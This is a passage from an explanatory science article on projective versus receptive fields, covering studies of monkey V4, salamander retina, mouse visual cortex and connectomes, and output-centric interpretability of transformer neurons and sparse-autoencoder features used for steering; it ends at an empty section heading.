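Area V4 lies further along the pathway the brain uses to recognize objects. Hanazawa and Komatsu reported in 2001 that most V4 neurons were sensitive to the direction in which brightness changed across the elements of a textured surface, and that more of them preferred vertical changes. Light from above tends to produce vertical changes on bumps and hollows, so one might expect this bias in a visual system that assumes overhead light.

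Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009), in *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, looked for the same bias with more complicated objects. They made images of eight randomly deformed spheres, each lit from four directions, and recorded from 124 V4 neurons in two monkeys. The images drove responses in 119 of the neurons.

They also needed flat images for comparison, since a cell might respond to a simple property of a shaded picture, such as its average brightness. One set of controls rearranged pieces of the original image within the object's outline, and another scrambled the image's pixels. A third reduced the image to two shades of gray, which preserved the layout of light and dark areas but removed the gradual shading that made the object look solid.

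The object's shape affected the responses of 53 neurons, and the direction of the light affected those of 65. Most of these effects were weak, and only 23 neurons met a stricter standard for selectivity to shape, 23 for the direction of light, and six for both. Unlike Hanazawa and Komatsu, Arcizet and colleagues found no preference for vertical lighting. They suggested that the light's direction may have been less obvious on their objects because the objects' surfaces had several complex curves.

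Of the 119 neurons, 93 responded differently to the solid-looking images than to the flat controls, but they did not consistently respond more strongly to the solid ones. Sixty neurons distinguished the solid images from the rearranged ones, and 36 of those responded more strongly to the rearranged version.

Arcizet and colleagues grouped the images by how similarly 40 of the neurons responded to them. One group contained all 32 solid images and only five of the 32 rearranged images. The scrambled images were much further away. Together, the neurons could therefore separate solid-looking images from flat ones, although few could do so reliably alone. The shading network similarly represented curvature by the joint activity of broadly tuned units.

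Within the solid group, however, the images were arranged by the direction of the light, not the object's shape. The shading network's outputs had to ignore the direction of the light. Arcizet and colleagues concluded that areas beyond V4 must do more processing before the brain can identify an object under different lighting. But their objects shared bumps and ridges, so a neuron tuned to local curvature might have responded to several objects and looked unselective. The monkeys also only had to look at a central spot, and training them to recognize the objects might have changed the responses.

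*Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision* (Srinath, Emonds and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger role for solid shape in V4. In recordings from awake monkeys, roughly half of the neurons responded more strongly to solid shapes than to flat ones, and were more sharply tuned to them. The images conveyed depth through shading, highlights, reflections, refraction and the difference between the two eyes' views. Two-photon imaging, a microscope technique that shows the activity of many neighboring cells at once, revealed that V4 processes flat and solid shapes in separate groups of neurons. Physiologists had studied V4 for almost 50 years mainly as an area that processes flat patterns, so they had seldom tested its cells for a preference for solid shape.

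Srinath and colleagues also found that AlexNet encodes solid shape in its early layers. AlexNet was trained only to classify photographs, so a network can develop such signals without being trained to report the shape of a surface. A preference for solid shape, like a preference for edges, therefore does not show whether later stages use the signal to judge depth, recognize objects or guide a hand.

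Flat shape is a parallel case. Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curvature of an object's outline at a particular position around its center. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes units with similar tuning in AlexNet, and notes that it is still uncertain how this tuning arises in the brain or how the brain uses it.

More recent work examines how the various preferences fit together. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) describes "digital twins" of V4, deep networks fitted to its responses to tens of thousands of natural images. Researchers can show a digital twin far more images than they could show a monkey and test, for example, whether a neuron selective for outlines also prefers solid surfaces. But a digital twin imitates a neuron's responses, so even a perfect one would still provide only an input-side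 description.

### Backpropagation and the brain

The biologist Francis Crick raised a different objection to drawing conclusions about the brain from trained networks. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he argued that backpropagation is an unrealistic account of how the brain learns. A hidden unit's error signal depends on the errors of the units it feeds. In the brain, this information would have to travel quickly backwards along the axon from the synapses to the cell body, which Crick considered highly unlikely.

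The shading network's training was also artificial because it required the correct curvature for each of the 2,000 images. A young animal may learn about shape by touching objects or moving around them, but it doesn't receive the desired activity of 24 output neurons.

Lehky and Sejnowski replied that the trained network is a hypothesis about how cortex might solve the problem, not about how it learns to. A network's behavior depends on its weights, however they were produced. If someone had worked out the shading network's weights by hand, its hidden units would still have oriented receptive fields and would still help to estimate curvature. This reply is sufficient for the argument that a unit's function cannot be inferred from its receptive field alone.

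It is a less complete defense of the network as a model of cortex, because training method and architecture can influence which solution a network finds. Slashdot's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain* describes an analysis by MIT researchers of more than 11,000 networks trained to simulate grid cells, neurons involved in navigation. The researchers found that the networks produced grid-cell-like activity only under very specific constraints that biological systems lack. A resemblance to the brain can therefore come from the designers' choices rather than from the task.

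Sparse coding helps to answer this worry for oriented receptive fields, because it produces them without backpropagation. Olshausen and Field used a different objective and a different learning rule, and still obtained fields like those of simple cells. They noted that their rule could work through local interactions in a network, though it requires the remaining error at each point of the image. That error depends on all the active units, so neurons would need some way to share that information.

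But sparse coding offers no such support for the rest of the shading network's solution. It cannot show whether cortex contains cells that behave like the orientation, convexity and ratio units, because those classes depend on connections to neurons that represent curvature. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz described a network that approximates backpropagation with local changes to its synapses. Their work makes the learning procedure less implausible, but even a realistic procedure would not show which task the cortex had learned.

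Testing the proposed solution would require finding neurons tuned to surface curvature and determining how cells with oriented fields contribute to their responses. Recordings from V4 have identified neurons that respond to solid shape, but they do not show how those responses arise. Chen, Srinath and Connor (2025), in *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models*, wrote that almost nothing is known about how the brain computes shape information from lower-level inputs, and they looked for candidate explanations in trained networks.

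## Measuring projective fields in nervous systems

Van Hemmen and Sejnowski (2006) asked experts on the brain to formulate one open problem each for *23 Problems in Systems Neuroscience*. Sejnowski's own essay, published eighteen years after the shading network appeared in *Nature*, was titled "What Are the Projective Fields of Cortical Neurons?" By then, physiologists had been mapping the receptive fields of cortical cells for nearly fifty years.

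### Activating one cell and recording many

To map a projective field, an experimenter has to control one cell and record all the cells it influences, whereas mapping a receptive field involves recording one cell and controlling what appears on a screen. The experimenter has to drive the chosen cell directly without driving its neighbors, because a pattern on the screen excites thousands of cells at once, making it impossible to tell which of them caused a change in other cells. The cells that the chosen cell influences may be numerous and far apart, and each also receives signals from many others, so one cell's contribution is easily lost in the normal variation in firing.

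A map of the cell's connections is not enough to measure its projective field, because the cell can also affect others through intermediate neurons, which the hidden units in the shading network could not do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra impulse in neuron A directly adds 0.2 impulses to neuron B. It also adds 0.5 impulses to an inhibitory neuron, and each impulse from that neuron removes 0.6 from B. The indirect effect is 0.5 × −0.6 = −0.3, so B fires 0.1 fewer impulses for each extra impulse in A, even though A's only direct connection to B is excitatory.

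### An amacrine cell in the retina

The recording is easier in the retina because an array of electrodes can pick up the impulses of many ganglion cells at once from an isolated piece of it. Photoreceptors pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, and the ganglion cells carry all the retina's output to the brain. Amacrine cells, which are mostly inhibitory, modify the signals on their way from bipolar to ganglion cells.

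De Vries, Baccus and Meister (2011) studied one type of salamander amacrine cell in *The Projective Field of a Retinal Amacrine Cell*. The cell has a small receptive field and gives a sustained response when the light dims. Its output reaches a much larger region, where it affects nearly every ganglion cell within range of its dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. Other amacrine cells are more selective about which ganglion cells they affect.

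The amacrine cell changed how sensitive the ganglion cells were to light, but not the time course of their responses. A hidden unit in the shading network instead added to an output unit's total or subtracted from it. If a ganglion cell fires 20 impulses a second to a bright spot and 10 to a dim one, subtracting 5 would leave 15 and 5, while halving the cell's sensitivity would leave 10 and 5. A single outgoing weight describes the subtraction, but not the change in sensitivity.

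When de Vries and colleagues depolarized the amacrine cell, which increases its output, nearby ganglion cells became less sensitive and more distant ones became more sensitive. The projective field therefore had a center and an opposing surround, like many receptive fields.

This change of sign occurred even within the receptive field of a single ganglion cell. If the amacrine cell had acted on the ganglion cell as a whole, it should have changed the response to light in the same direction in every part of the field. De Vries and colleagues therefore concluded that it acted earlier, on the terminals of the bipolar cells that supply different parts of the field.

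### Bipolar cells and their targets

Bipolar cells lie between the retina's input and output cells, like the hidden units in the shading network. Asari and Meister (2014), in *The Projective Field of Retinal Bipolar Cells*, measured where their signals go. They inserted a fine electrode into one bipolar cell of an isolated salamander retina and injected current for a second at a time to either raise the cell's voltage (depolarize it) or lower it (hyperpolarize it). Meanwhile, they recorded impulses from many nearby ganglion cells. They also showed the retina a flickering checkerboard to map each cell's receptive field, and used the distance between the centers of two cells' fields as the distance between the cells.

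For each pair of cells they calculated a projection strength:

(r_dep − r_hyp) / √[(s_dep² + s_hyp²) / 2]

Here r_dep and r_hyp are the ganglion cell's average firing rates while the bipolar cell is depolarized and hyperpolarized, and s_dep and s_hyp are the standard deviations of those rates from trial to trial. If the rates are 10 and 4 impulses a second and both standard deviations are 3, the strength is 2. A negative value means the ganglion cell fires more when the bipolar cell is hyperpolarized. Dividing by the standard deviation lets us compare steady cells with erratic ones, but it expresses the strength in standard deviations rather than impulses per second.

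The same bipolar cell could excite one ganglion cell and inhibit another. Depolarizing a bipolar cell made about half of the ganglion cells right next to it fire more, and this proportion fell with distance. Inhibitory effects were less than a tenth as common. Bipolar cells excite the cells they contact directly, so the inhibition must have passed through amacrine cells. Asari and Meister suspected they had missed many inhibitory effects, because a single bipolar cell may not drive an amacrine cell hard enough for it to pass the signal on.

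The ganglion cells also differed in timing, even when the projection strengths were the same. Some reached their peak firing rate about 10 milliseconds after the current began, and others took about a second.

Across 66 bipolar cells, the projective field averaged 0.42 millimeters in diameter, compared with 0.16 millimeters for the receptive field. Some bipolar cells influenced ganglion cells more than a millimeter away, although direct contact should be possible only up to about 0.35 millimeters. To find out how the signals traveled so far, Asari and Meister blocked possible routes with drugs. Blocking inhibition strengthened the projections but left their reach about the same (10 bipolar cells and 283 ganglion cells). Blocking gap junctions, the channels that connect some cells electrically, weakened the projections and eliminated the most distant ones (8 bipolar cells and 444 ganglion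 cells). At least some of the long-range influence had therefore probably spread sideways through electrically connected cells.

Asari and Meister also sorted the cells into types by their responses to light. They found projections between almost every type of bipolar cell and every type of ganglion cell. Excitatory projections were more common between two ON cells (which respond when light brightens) or two OFF cells (which respond when it dims), while inhibitory projections were more common between an ON cell and an OFF cell. In the retina, a bipolar cell's receptive field therefore gives some information about its projective field. Knowing that a cell is an OFF cell helps predict which ganglion cells it will excite, though not reliably for any one pair.

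### The same cell in a different scene

Asari and Meister made most of these measurements in the dark, when the retina was quiet. They repeated the current injections in 15 of the bipolar cells while flickering light covered the whole retina. Most projections became much weaker, excitatory ones became several times rarer, and the most distant became undetectable. One likely reason is that a ganglion cell already receiving strong input responds less to each additional signal.

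In another test, with 27 bipolar cells and 1,309 ganglion cells, they moved a striped pattern over the retina outside a one-millimeter-wide circle around the bipolar cell. The pattern did not change the baseline activity of the bipolar cell or of the ganglion cells near it, but it weakened about a quarter of the projections and strengthened about a tenth.

These changes depended on the types of both the bipolar cell and the ganglion cell. Slow OFF bipolar cells gained influence over ON/OFF ganglion cells, which respond to both brightening and dimming, but lost influence over OFF ganglion cells. Fast OFF bipolar cells generally lost influence over all types of ganglion cell. An ON/OFF ganglion cell could therefore receive more from one bipolar cell and less from another at the same time. This would be hard to explain if the distant pattern had made a whole cell more or less responsive, so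 Asari and Meister concluded that the pattern acted on particular connections.

They also tested whether one can combine the two kinds of field to predict what a ganglion cell responds to. If the retina were linear, so that all effects simply added up, a ganglion cell's receptive field R_G would follow from the receptive field R_B and projective field P_B of the bipolar cells:

R_G(x) = Σ_y R_B(x − y) P_B(−y)

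The sum runs over bipolar cells at positions y, with each cell's receptive field weighted by its effect on the ganglion cell. If the bipolar cells' receptive and projective fields are both bell-shaped, the square of the predicted diameter of the ganglion cell's receptive field is the sum of the squares of their diameters. With the average diameters, that gives √(0.16² + 0.42²), or about 0.45 millimeters, but the measured receptive fields of ganglion cells averaged 0.24 millimeters. To produce that average, the projective fields would have to be only about 0.18 millimeters across.

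Part of the mismatch probably comes from the lighting. Asari and Meister mapped the ganglion cells' receptive fields with a flickering stimulus, and flicker shrinks the projective fields. Undetected inhibition at a distance could also contribute. Either way, a projective field measured in the dark doesn't reliably show what the bipolar cell contributes when the animal is looking at something.

### Single neurons in mouse visual cortex

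Cortex is harder to study than the retina because its neurons form dense loops and it has no single output layer to record. In *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, Chettih and Harvey (2019) studied layer 2/3, near the surface of the mouse's primary visual cortex. Neurons there produced a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active, and a few dozen excitatory neurons in each mouse also produced a protein that makes a cell fire under laser light. One laser scanned the population to record activity while another stimulated a chosen neuron.

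Each stimulation added an estimated six impulses in a quarter of a second, based on electrode recordings of nine cells in anesthetized mice. In the main experiment, awake mice watched faint moving stripes. Chettih and Harvey compared each trial with trials in which they showed the same stripes but aimed the laser at a spot without a light-sensitive neuron. They excluded cells within 25 micrometers of the target because the laser might have excited those directly. They stimulated 518 neurons and measured 153,689 pairs.

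Stimulating one neuron changed another's activity by only about 2.1 percent of its normal trial-to-trial variation. Chettih and Harvey repeated each stimulation 150 to 200 times, but estimated that they would need about 2,500 repeats for the signal from a single pair to equal the noise. The experiment therefore gives reliable averages over thousands of pairs, but not the projective field of any particular neuron.

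On average, a stimulated neuron excited cells less than 70 micrometers away and inhibited cells farther away, most strongly at about 110 micrometers. The effects balanced out beyond 300 micrometers. Fewer of the measured cells were nearby than farther away, so stimulating an excitatory neuron reduced the activity of the others overall.

Chettih and Harvey then asked how a neuron's influence depended on what it responded to. Earlier studies had found that excitatory neurons with similar preferences connect to each other more often and more strongly, which suggested that they would amplify each other's responses. Theories of efficient coding instead predicted that similar neurons would compete. To decide between these predictions, Chettih and Harvey measured each neuron's responses to many kinds of stripes in separate sessions, then used regression to separate the effect of similar tuning from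 the effects of distance and of shared random fluctuations.

On average, the effect was competitive. A neuron suppressed others with similar tuning more than those with different tuning, at every distance examined. The suppression depended on similarity in preferred orientation and flicker rate. Similarity in preferred stripe width had no detectable effect, although many neurons were tuned to it. A receptive field may therefore include properties that have little to do with how a neuron affects its neighbors.

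However, when two neurons' activity rose and fell together very closely, stimulating one tended to excite the other. Such pairs were rare. Chettih and Harvey suggested that small pools of nearly identical neurons might support each other while competing with other pools.

The competition also changed what the population as a whole conveyed. When the stripes on the screen matched the stimulated neuron's preferred orientation, the other neurons' response to that orientation fell by about 2 percent, and a decoder (a statistical procedure for estimating the orientation from their activity) became about 2 percent less accurate. Stimulating a neuron that responds to vertical stripes thus made its neighbors respond less to them. One plausible reading is that the neuron made some of its neighbors' signals redundant. Its firing need not have counted as evidence against vertical, because its own signal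 still reached other parts of the brain.

Chettih and Harvey illustrated this with a simple model network. They gave it a mixture of stripes at 60 and 120 degrees, which also partly excited neurons that prefer 90. When similar neurons inhibited each other, the neurons that prefer 60 and 120 suppressed those in between, and the activity separated into two peaks. Without this selective inhibition, the network roughly copied its blurred input. This competition would also help produce a sparse code like Olshausen and Field's.

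These measurements cover only part of a projective field in Lehky and Sejnowski's sense. Chettih and Harvey recorded nearby neurons in the same layer, so their results show how a neuron changes the activity around it, but not how later stages such as V2 or V4 use its signals.

### Stimulating groups of neurons

Neurons in a living brain rarely change their firing one at a time. Oldenburg, Hendricks and colleagues (2024), in *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, used holograms to split a laser beam and stimulate ten chosen neurons together. They tested 160 groups in 13 mice, mostly without a visual stimulus, so that the effects would come from the local circuit.

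The average effect was again suppression. About 5.6 percent of the unstimulated neurons became significantly less active, and 2.3 percent became significantly more active. Activity tended to rise in cells within 30 micrometers of a stimulated neuron and fall in those 50 to 150 micrometers away.

Groups of ten neurons suppressed the surrounding cells more when they were compact than when they were scattered, and most when they were compact and shared an orientation preference. Oldenburg and colleagues proposed that excitatory neurons close together send signals to the same inhibitory neurons, which then suppress a wide area. In that case, a neuron's effect on a distant cell depends partly on which of its neighbors are firing. The researchers pointed out that one neuron's influence can be quite different from a coordinated group's, so a complete set of single-neuron measurements might still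 fail to predict what happens during normal vision.

In an earlier conference abstract, Oldenburg, Handy and colleagues (2022) pointed out an apparent conflict. Chettih and Harvey had found suppression, but Marshel and colleagues (2019) had found that stimulating 20 neurons was enough to drive a mouse's behavior, which suggested that the circuit amplifies small signals. The mouse's behavior shows that downstream neurons used the signals, but not which route the signals took.

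Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the strength of the visual input. Kong, Butti and colleagues (2025), in *Single-cell optogenetic perturbations reveal stimulus-dependent network interactions*, stimulated single neurons in the primary visual cortex of ferrets, where neighboring neurons tend to share an orientation preference. The influence of one excitatory neuron on others shifted from facilitation to suppression as visual contrast increased. Kong and colleagues thought high contrast probably engages inhibitory neurons differently.

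### What wiring diagrams add

Stimulation experiments measure effects without showing which connections produce them, while connectomes, or maps of the connections between neurons, show the connections without measuring their effects. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a connectome of about a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue for electron microscopy, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. For many neurons, they could therefore look up both what excited the cell and which cells it contacted.

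Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used these data to compare connected neurons with pairs whose branches came close enough to connect but did not. Connected neurons were more similar in the visual features they preferred, both within the primary visual cortex and between visual areas. The targets of a single neuron also resembled one another more than this tendency to connect with similar neurons would explain. This is the cortical evidence closest to the diagrams of outgoing weights that Sejnowski and Lehky published, because it shows which kinds of cell receive a given neuron's signals.

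A neuron can connect preferentially to similar neurons and still suppress their responses. Chettih and Harvey knew of this preference from earlier, smaller studies, and still found that similar neurons mostly suppressed each other. This can happen if the direct excitation is weaker than the inhibition that arrives through other cells, as in the example of neurons A and B. Oldenburg and colleagues reported that their own model reproduced the measured effects only when excitatory neurons with similar tuning connected to each other very locally and also converged on inhibitory neurons with the same tuning. Another of the MICrONS papers, by Casey Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, found that individual inhibitory neurons often target particular types of excitatory cell, so the inhibitory wiring is selective enough to make this arrangement plausible.

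With a connectome of a whole brain, researchers can follow the indirect routes too. The connectome of an adult fruit fly, completed in 2024, has about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a computer model. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determined whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The researchers then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and saw which others fired. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and that the fly needs to begin feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would activate motor neurons, in effect calculating each one's projective field all the way to the muscles. The researchers checked these predictions by stimulating such neurons in real flies.

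Janne Lappalainen and colleagues trained a model of the fly's motion-vision system to detect motion, an approach closer to that of the shading network. The connectome fixed which cell types connected to which, and training set unknown quantities such as the strength of individual synapses. After training, many of the model's cells responded like the real cells that physiologists had measured, so the wiring and the task together were a good guide to function in this system. But the researchers mostly compared what excites each cell, and a model can reproduce those responses without getting every outgoing effect right.

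The nematode worm *C. elegans* provides the most direct comparison between wiring and influence. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a nearly complete map of their connections since 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues reported that they had stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others, measuring the effect of one neuron on another for more than 23,000 pairs. The effects often differed from predictions based on the wiring. Some signals traveled without synapses, through molecules that one neuron released and another detected at a distance. In mutant worms that could not release these molecules normally, some of the effects disappeared.

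## Reading units by their outputs in present-day networks

The main obstacle to mapping projective fields in artificial networks is size. Sejnowski and Lehky had 27 diagrams to look at, while a language model may have hundreds of thousands of hidden units. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how such networks work inside, have mostly taken the physiologists' shortcut. They run a large collection of text or images through the network, find the inputs that activate a unit most, and name the unit after what those inputs have in common. Since 2025, several groups have tested how well such names predict a unit's effect on the output, and have tried describing units by their outgoing weights instead.

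### Curve detectors in an image classifier

Outgoing connections already played a small part in the "circuits" research of 2020 and 2021. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argued that studying the connections between a network's neurons can reveal meaningful algorithms in its weights. One of its main examples was a family of units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines at particular angles.

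Most of the evidence came from the input side. According to *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, images generated to excite these units as strongly as possible always contained curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. Olah and colleagues also looked at where the units' signals went. Later units that respond to circles received input from the curve detectors, as expected if the network used them to represent curves. This test assumed that the circle units were labeled correctly, and those labels came from what excited them. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then reconstructed the curve-detection algorithm from the network's weights.

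### What a transformer neuron reads and writes

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Almost all current language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer uses this vector to compute an update, then adds the update to it. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. A closer match gives the token a higher score, which makes the model more likely to produce it.

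The neurons discussed here are the hidden units in a transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. In the simplest design, a neuron has one vector of reading weights, r, and one of writing weights, w. If x is the residual stream, the neuron's activation is

a = f(r · x)

The dot means multiplying matching components and adding the products, and f is a nonlinear function such as the rectified linear function. The neuron then adds a times w to the stream. Its reading and writing weights correspond to the incoming and outgoing weights in the shading network, but it writes to a shared stream that every later layer can read, rather than directly to output units with known meanings.

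To translate writing weights into words, researchers project them onto the vocabulary. If u is a token's stored vector, the neuron directly changes that token's score by

a (w · u)

Suppose a neuron has writing weights (1, −2) and an activation of 0.5, so it adds (0.5, −1) to the stream. The vocabulary has three tokens, with vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The neuron directly changes their scores by 1, −1 and −0.5, so it seems to promote the first token and suppress the other two.

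This calculation leaves out normalization. Before comparing the stream with the token vectors, a transformer rescales the stream to a standard size. Suppose for simplicity that it divides the stream by its length, and that the stream would be (3, 4) without this neuron. The neuron changes the stream to (3.5, 3), which is shorter, so the model divides by 4.61 instead of 5. The first token's score now rises by only 0.32, and the third token's score rises slightly instead of falling.

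It also leaves out the paths through later layers. Ignoring normalization again, suppose a later neuron has reading weights (2, 0) and writing weights (−1, 0). It outputs its total input if that is positive, and without the first neuron the total would be zero. The first neuron raises the total to 1, so the later neuron adds (−1, 0) to the stream. Together the two neurons add (−0.5, −1), which lowers the first token's score.

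| Token vector | Direct change in score | Change with normalization | Change with a later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.32 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −0.15 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.01 | −1.5 |

Both corrections depend on what else is in the residual stream, which varies with the input text. The projection should be more reliable for neurons near the end of a model, because few later layers can alter their effects.

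### Comparing the two sets of weights

In the shading network, a unit's receptive field and projective field could not be directly matched, because its incoming weights corresponded to positions in an image and its outgoing weights to orientations and curvatures. A transformer neuron reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so its input and output weights can be compared. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, made this comparison for every MLP neuron in 12 language models.

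The neurons in these models have two vectors of reading weights, r and a gate vector, g. The activation is

a = Swish(g · x) (r · x)

Swish is close to the rectified linear function but dips slightly below zero for weakly negative inputs. The activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its writing vector to the stream or subtract it. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both r and w leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. The sign of a reading weight therefore means little by itself, as in the shading network, whose hidden units had a similar symmetry.

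Gerstner and Schütze measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They call it enrichment when w is similar to r, so that the neuron adds more of what it detected, and depletion when w is roughly opposite to r, so that the neuron removes what it detected. If the gate responds to something else, the enrichment or depletion is conditional. For example, a neuron might strengthen a prediction of the word "review" only when the model is predicting a verb.

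They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below -0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, whose results they describe as representative, about 25 percent of neurons wrote along a direction that they also read. The share reached 50 percent in some early-middle layers. More than 80 percent of these neurons performed conditional enrichment. In all 12 models, the typical cosine between r and w was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end.

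For the remaining three-quarters of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, what a neuron reads is a poor guide to what it writes, at least geometrically. The cutoff makes the separation look sharper than it is. A neuron with r = (1, 0) and w = (1, −2) has a cosine of 0.45, so it just misses counting as enrichment. Gerstner and Schütze found that many neurons below the cutoff still wrote partly in the direction they read, and that vectors almost at right angles can represent very similar concepts. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), so a neuron can use both to detect the same concept.

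Six case studies from OLMo-7B illustrate the classes. An enrichment neuron promotes "review" when the stream already contains a prediction of that word. Another neuron, whose reading and writing weights are unrelated, detects that a word for a place is likely to follow and promotes "there". Its strongest activation came on the words "here or". The enrichment neuron would get the same name from its input as from its output, but both are needed to see that the second neuron helps complete the phrase "here or there".

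Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons that they expected to be easy to interpret, all from the last few layers. They had not yet tested the proposed roles by removing neurons. Like the three classes of unit in the shading network, these roles were inferred from the weights and from the inputs that activate the units.

### Describing features by their effects

Many researchers have avoided studying individual neurons because one neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Instead they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild one of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, much as Olshausen and Field's system rebuilt patches of photographs. Each pattern is the writing vector of one feature, and that feature's reading weights determine how active the feature is.

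Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three ways of describing features and neurons automatically. In the usual method, another language model describes what the passages that activate a feature most have in common. In the second, that language model is given the tokens at the top and bottom of the feature's vocabulary projection instead. The third method amplifies the feature while the model being studied processes 32 random passages, and identifies the tokens whose scores change most. This method runs the rest of the model, so it includes the normalization and later layers that the projection leaves out.

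The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model being studied continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

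Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested about 12,000 features and neurons from four language models. Descriptions based on activating passages did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins (up to 15 to 30 percentage points). Combining the methods generally worked best on both. One might expect each method to do better on its own test, but the size of the gap shows how much a description based on activating passages can miss.

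One feature, for example, was active mainly in passages about business and competition, but amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the activating passages would expect it to promote talk of finance.

The researchers also compared the input-side and output-side descriptions of 100 features by hand. The two were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent they covered different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example, and for another 23 percent the output-side description was a more general version of the input-side one. For the remaining 13 percent the descriptions had no clear relation. These figures probably overstate the agreement among features in general, because the comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests.

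Outgoing weights can help to find a unit's receptive field. Some features are "dead", meaning that no passage in a large collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma-2 2B and used their output-side descriptions to write new prompts. These prompts activated 62 percent of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9 percent of those in MLP layers. In 73 percent of the successful cases, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. They tried around 1,600 prompts per feature, so some successes may be due more to the number of attempts than to accurate descriptions.

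Neither Gur-Arieh and colleagues nor Gerstner and Schütze mention Lehky and Sejnowski's 1988 paper in their main text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues connect their approach to research on language models from 2021 and 2022, which described MLP neurons as memories that promote particular concepts and distinguished the information in a unit from the information the model uses. Interpretability researchers seem to have arrived at the distinction between receptive and projective fields largely on their own.

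### Choosing features for steering

Steering a model means changing its internal activity so that its output moves towards a chosen concept, for instance by amplifying a feature while the model generates text. This tests in practice whether a feature's name describes what the feature does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that earlier attempts often failed because people chose features by what activated them. They do not cite the 1988 paper either.

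They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens at the top of its vocabulary projection. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most activating tokens that appear among those 20. To find the output score, they strongly amplify the feature after the words "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 tokens the model then ranks highest. With r for its rank, p for its probability and V for the size of the vocabulary, they calculate

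P = (1 − r / V) p

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without amplification. Because the vocabulary is so large, the bracketed factor in P is close to 1 for any highly ranked token. The score is therefore roughly how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of a word it should promote.

A feature that responds to the word "primary" shows why both scores are necessary. Its vocabulary projection also consists of forms of "primary", so its input score is high (0.82) and its reading and writing sides seem to match. But its output score is almost zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers evidently used the feature's contribution as information about the text so far, not as a word to produce next. By contrast, a feature from a later layer whose projection consists of forms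 of "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

Among 2,600 features from Gemma-2 2B and 4,200 from Gemma-2 9B, those in the first half of the layers typically had high input scores, and those in the last third typically had high output scores. Features in between usually scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted a word that tends to follow the one they detected. For example, one feature that responded to "contact" made the model write "lenses".

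Arad and colleagues then steered with each feature and counted how often its 20 tokens appeared in the resulting text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The improvement also persisted among features from later layers alone, so the score does more than identify the right layers. However, the score and the steering test partly measure the same thing, because the score measures whether amplifying a feature raises the probability of one of these tokens, and the test counts the same tokens.

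AxBench, a separate benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent check. A language model rates each steered text on whether it includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The scores below are for an instruction-trained version of Gemma-2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
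| Autoencoder features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement over the reported results. The filtered scores were about 1.9 times those from their own rerun at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features failed the test, while the averages for other methods include them. Choosing features by their output effect clearly helped, but prompting the model still worked about twice as well.

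Another common shortcut is to choose the features whose activity correlates best with the desired behavior. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, the features with the highest correlation scores were not the best for steering. A feature's activity can correlate with a behavior without causing it, as the activity of heart cells does with running speed.

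### Detecting a word and saying it

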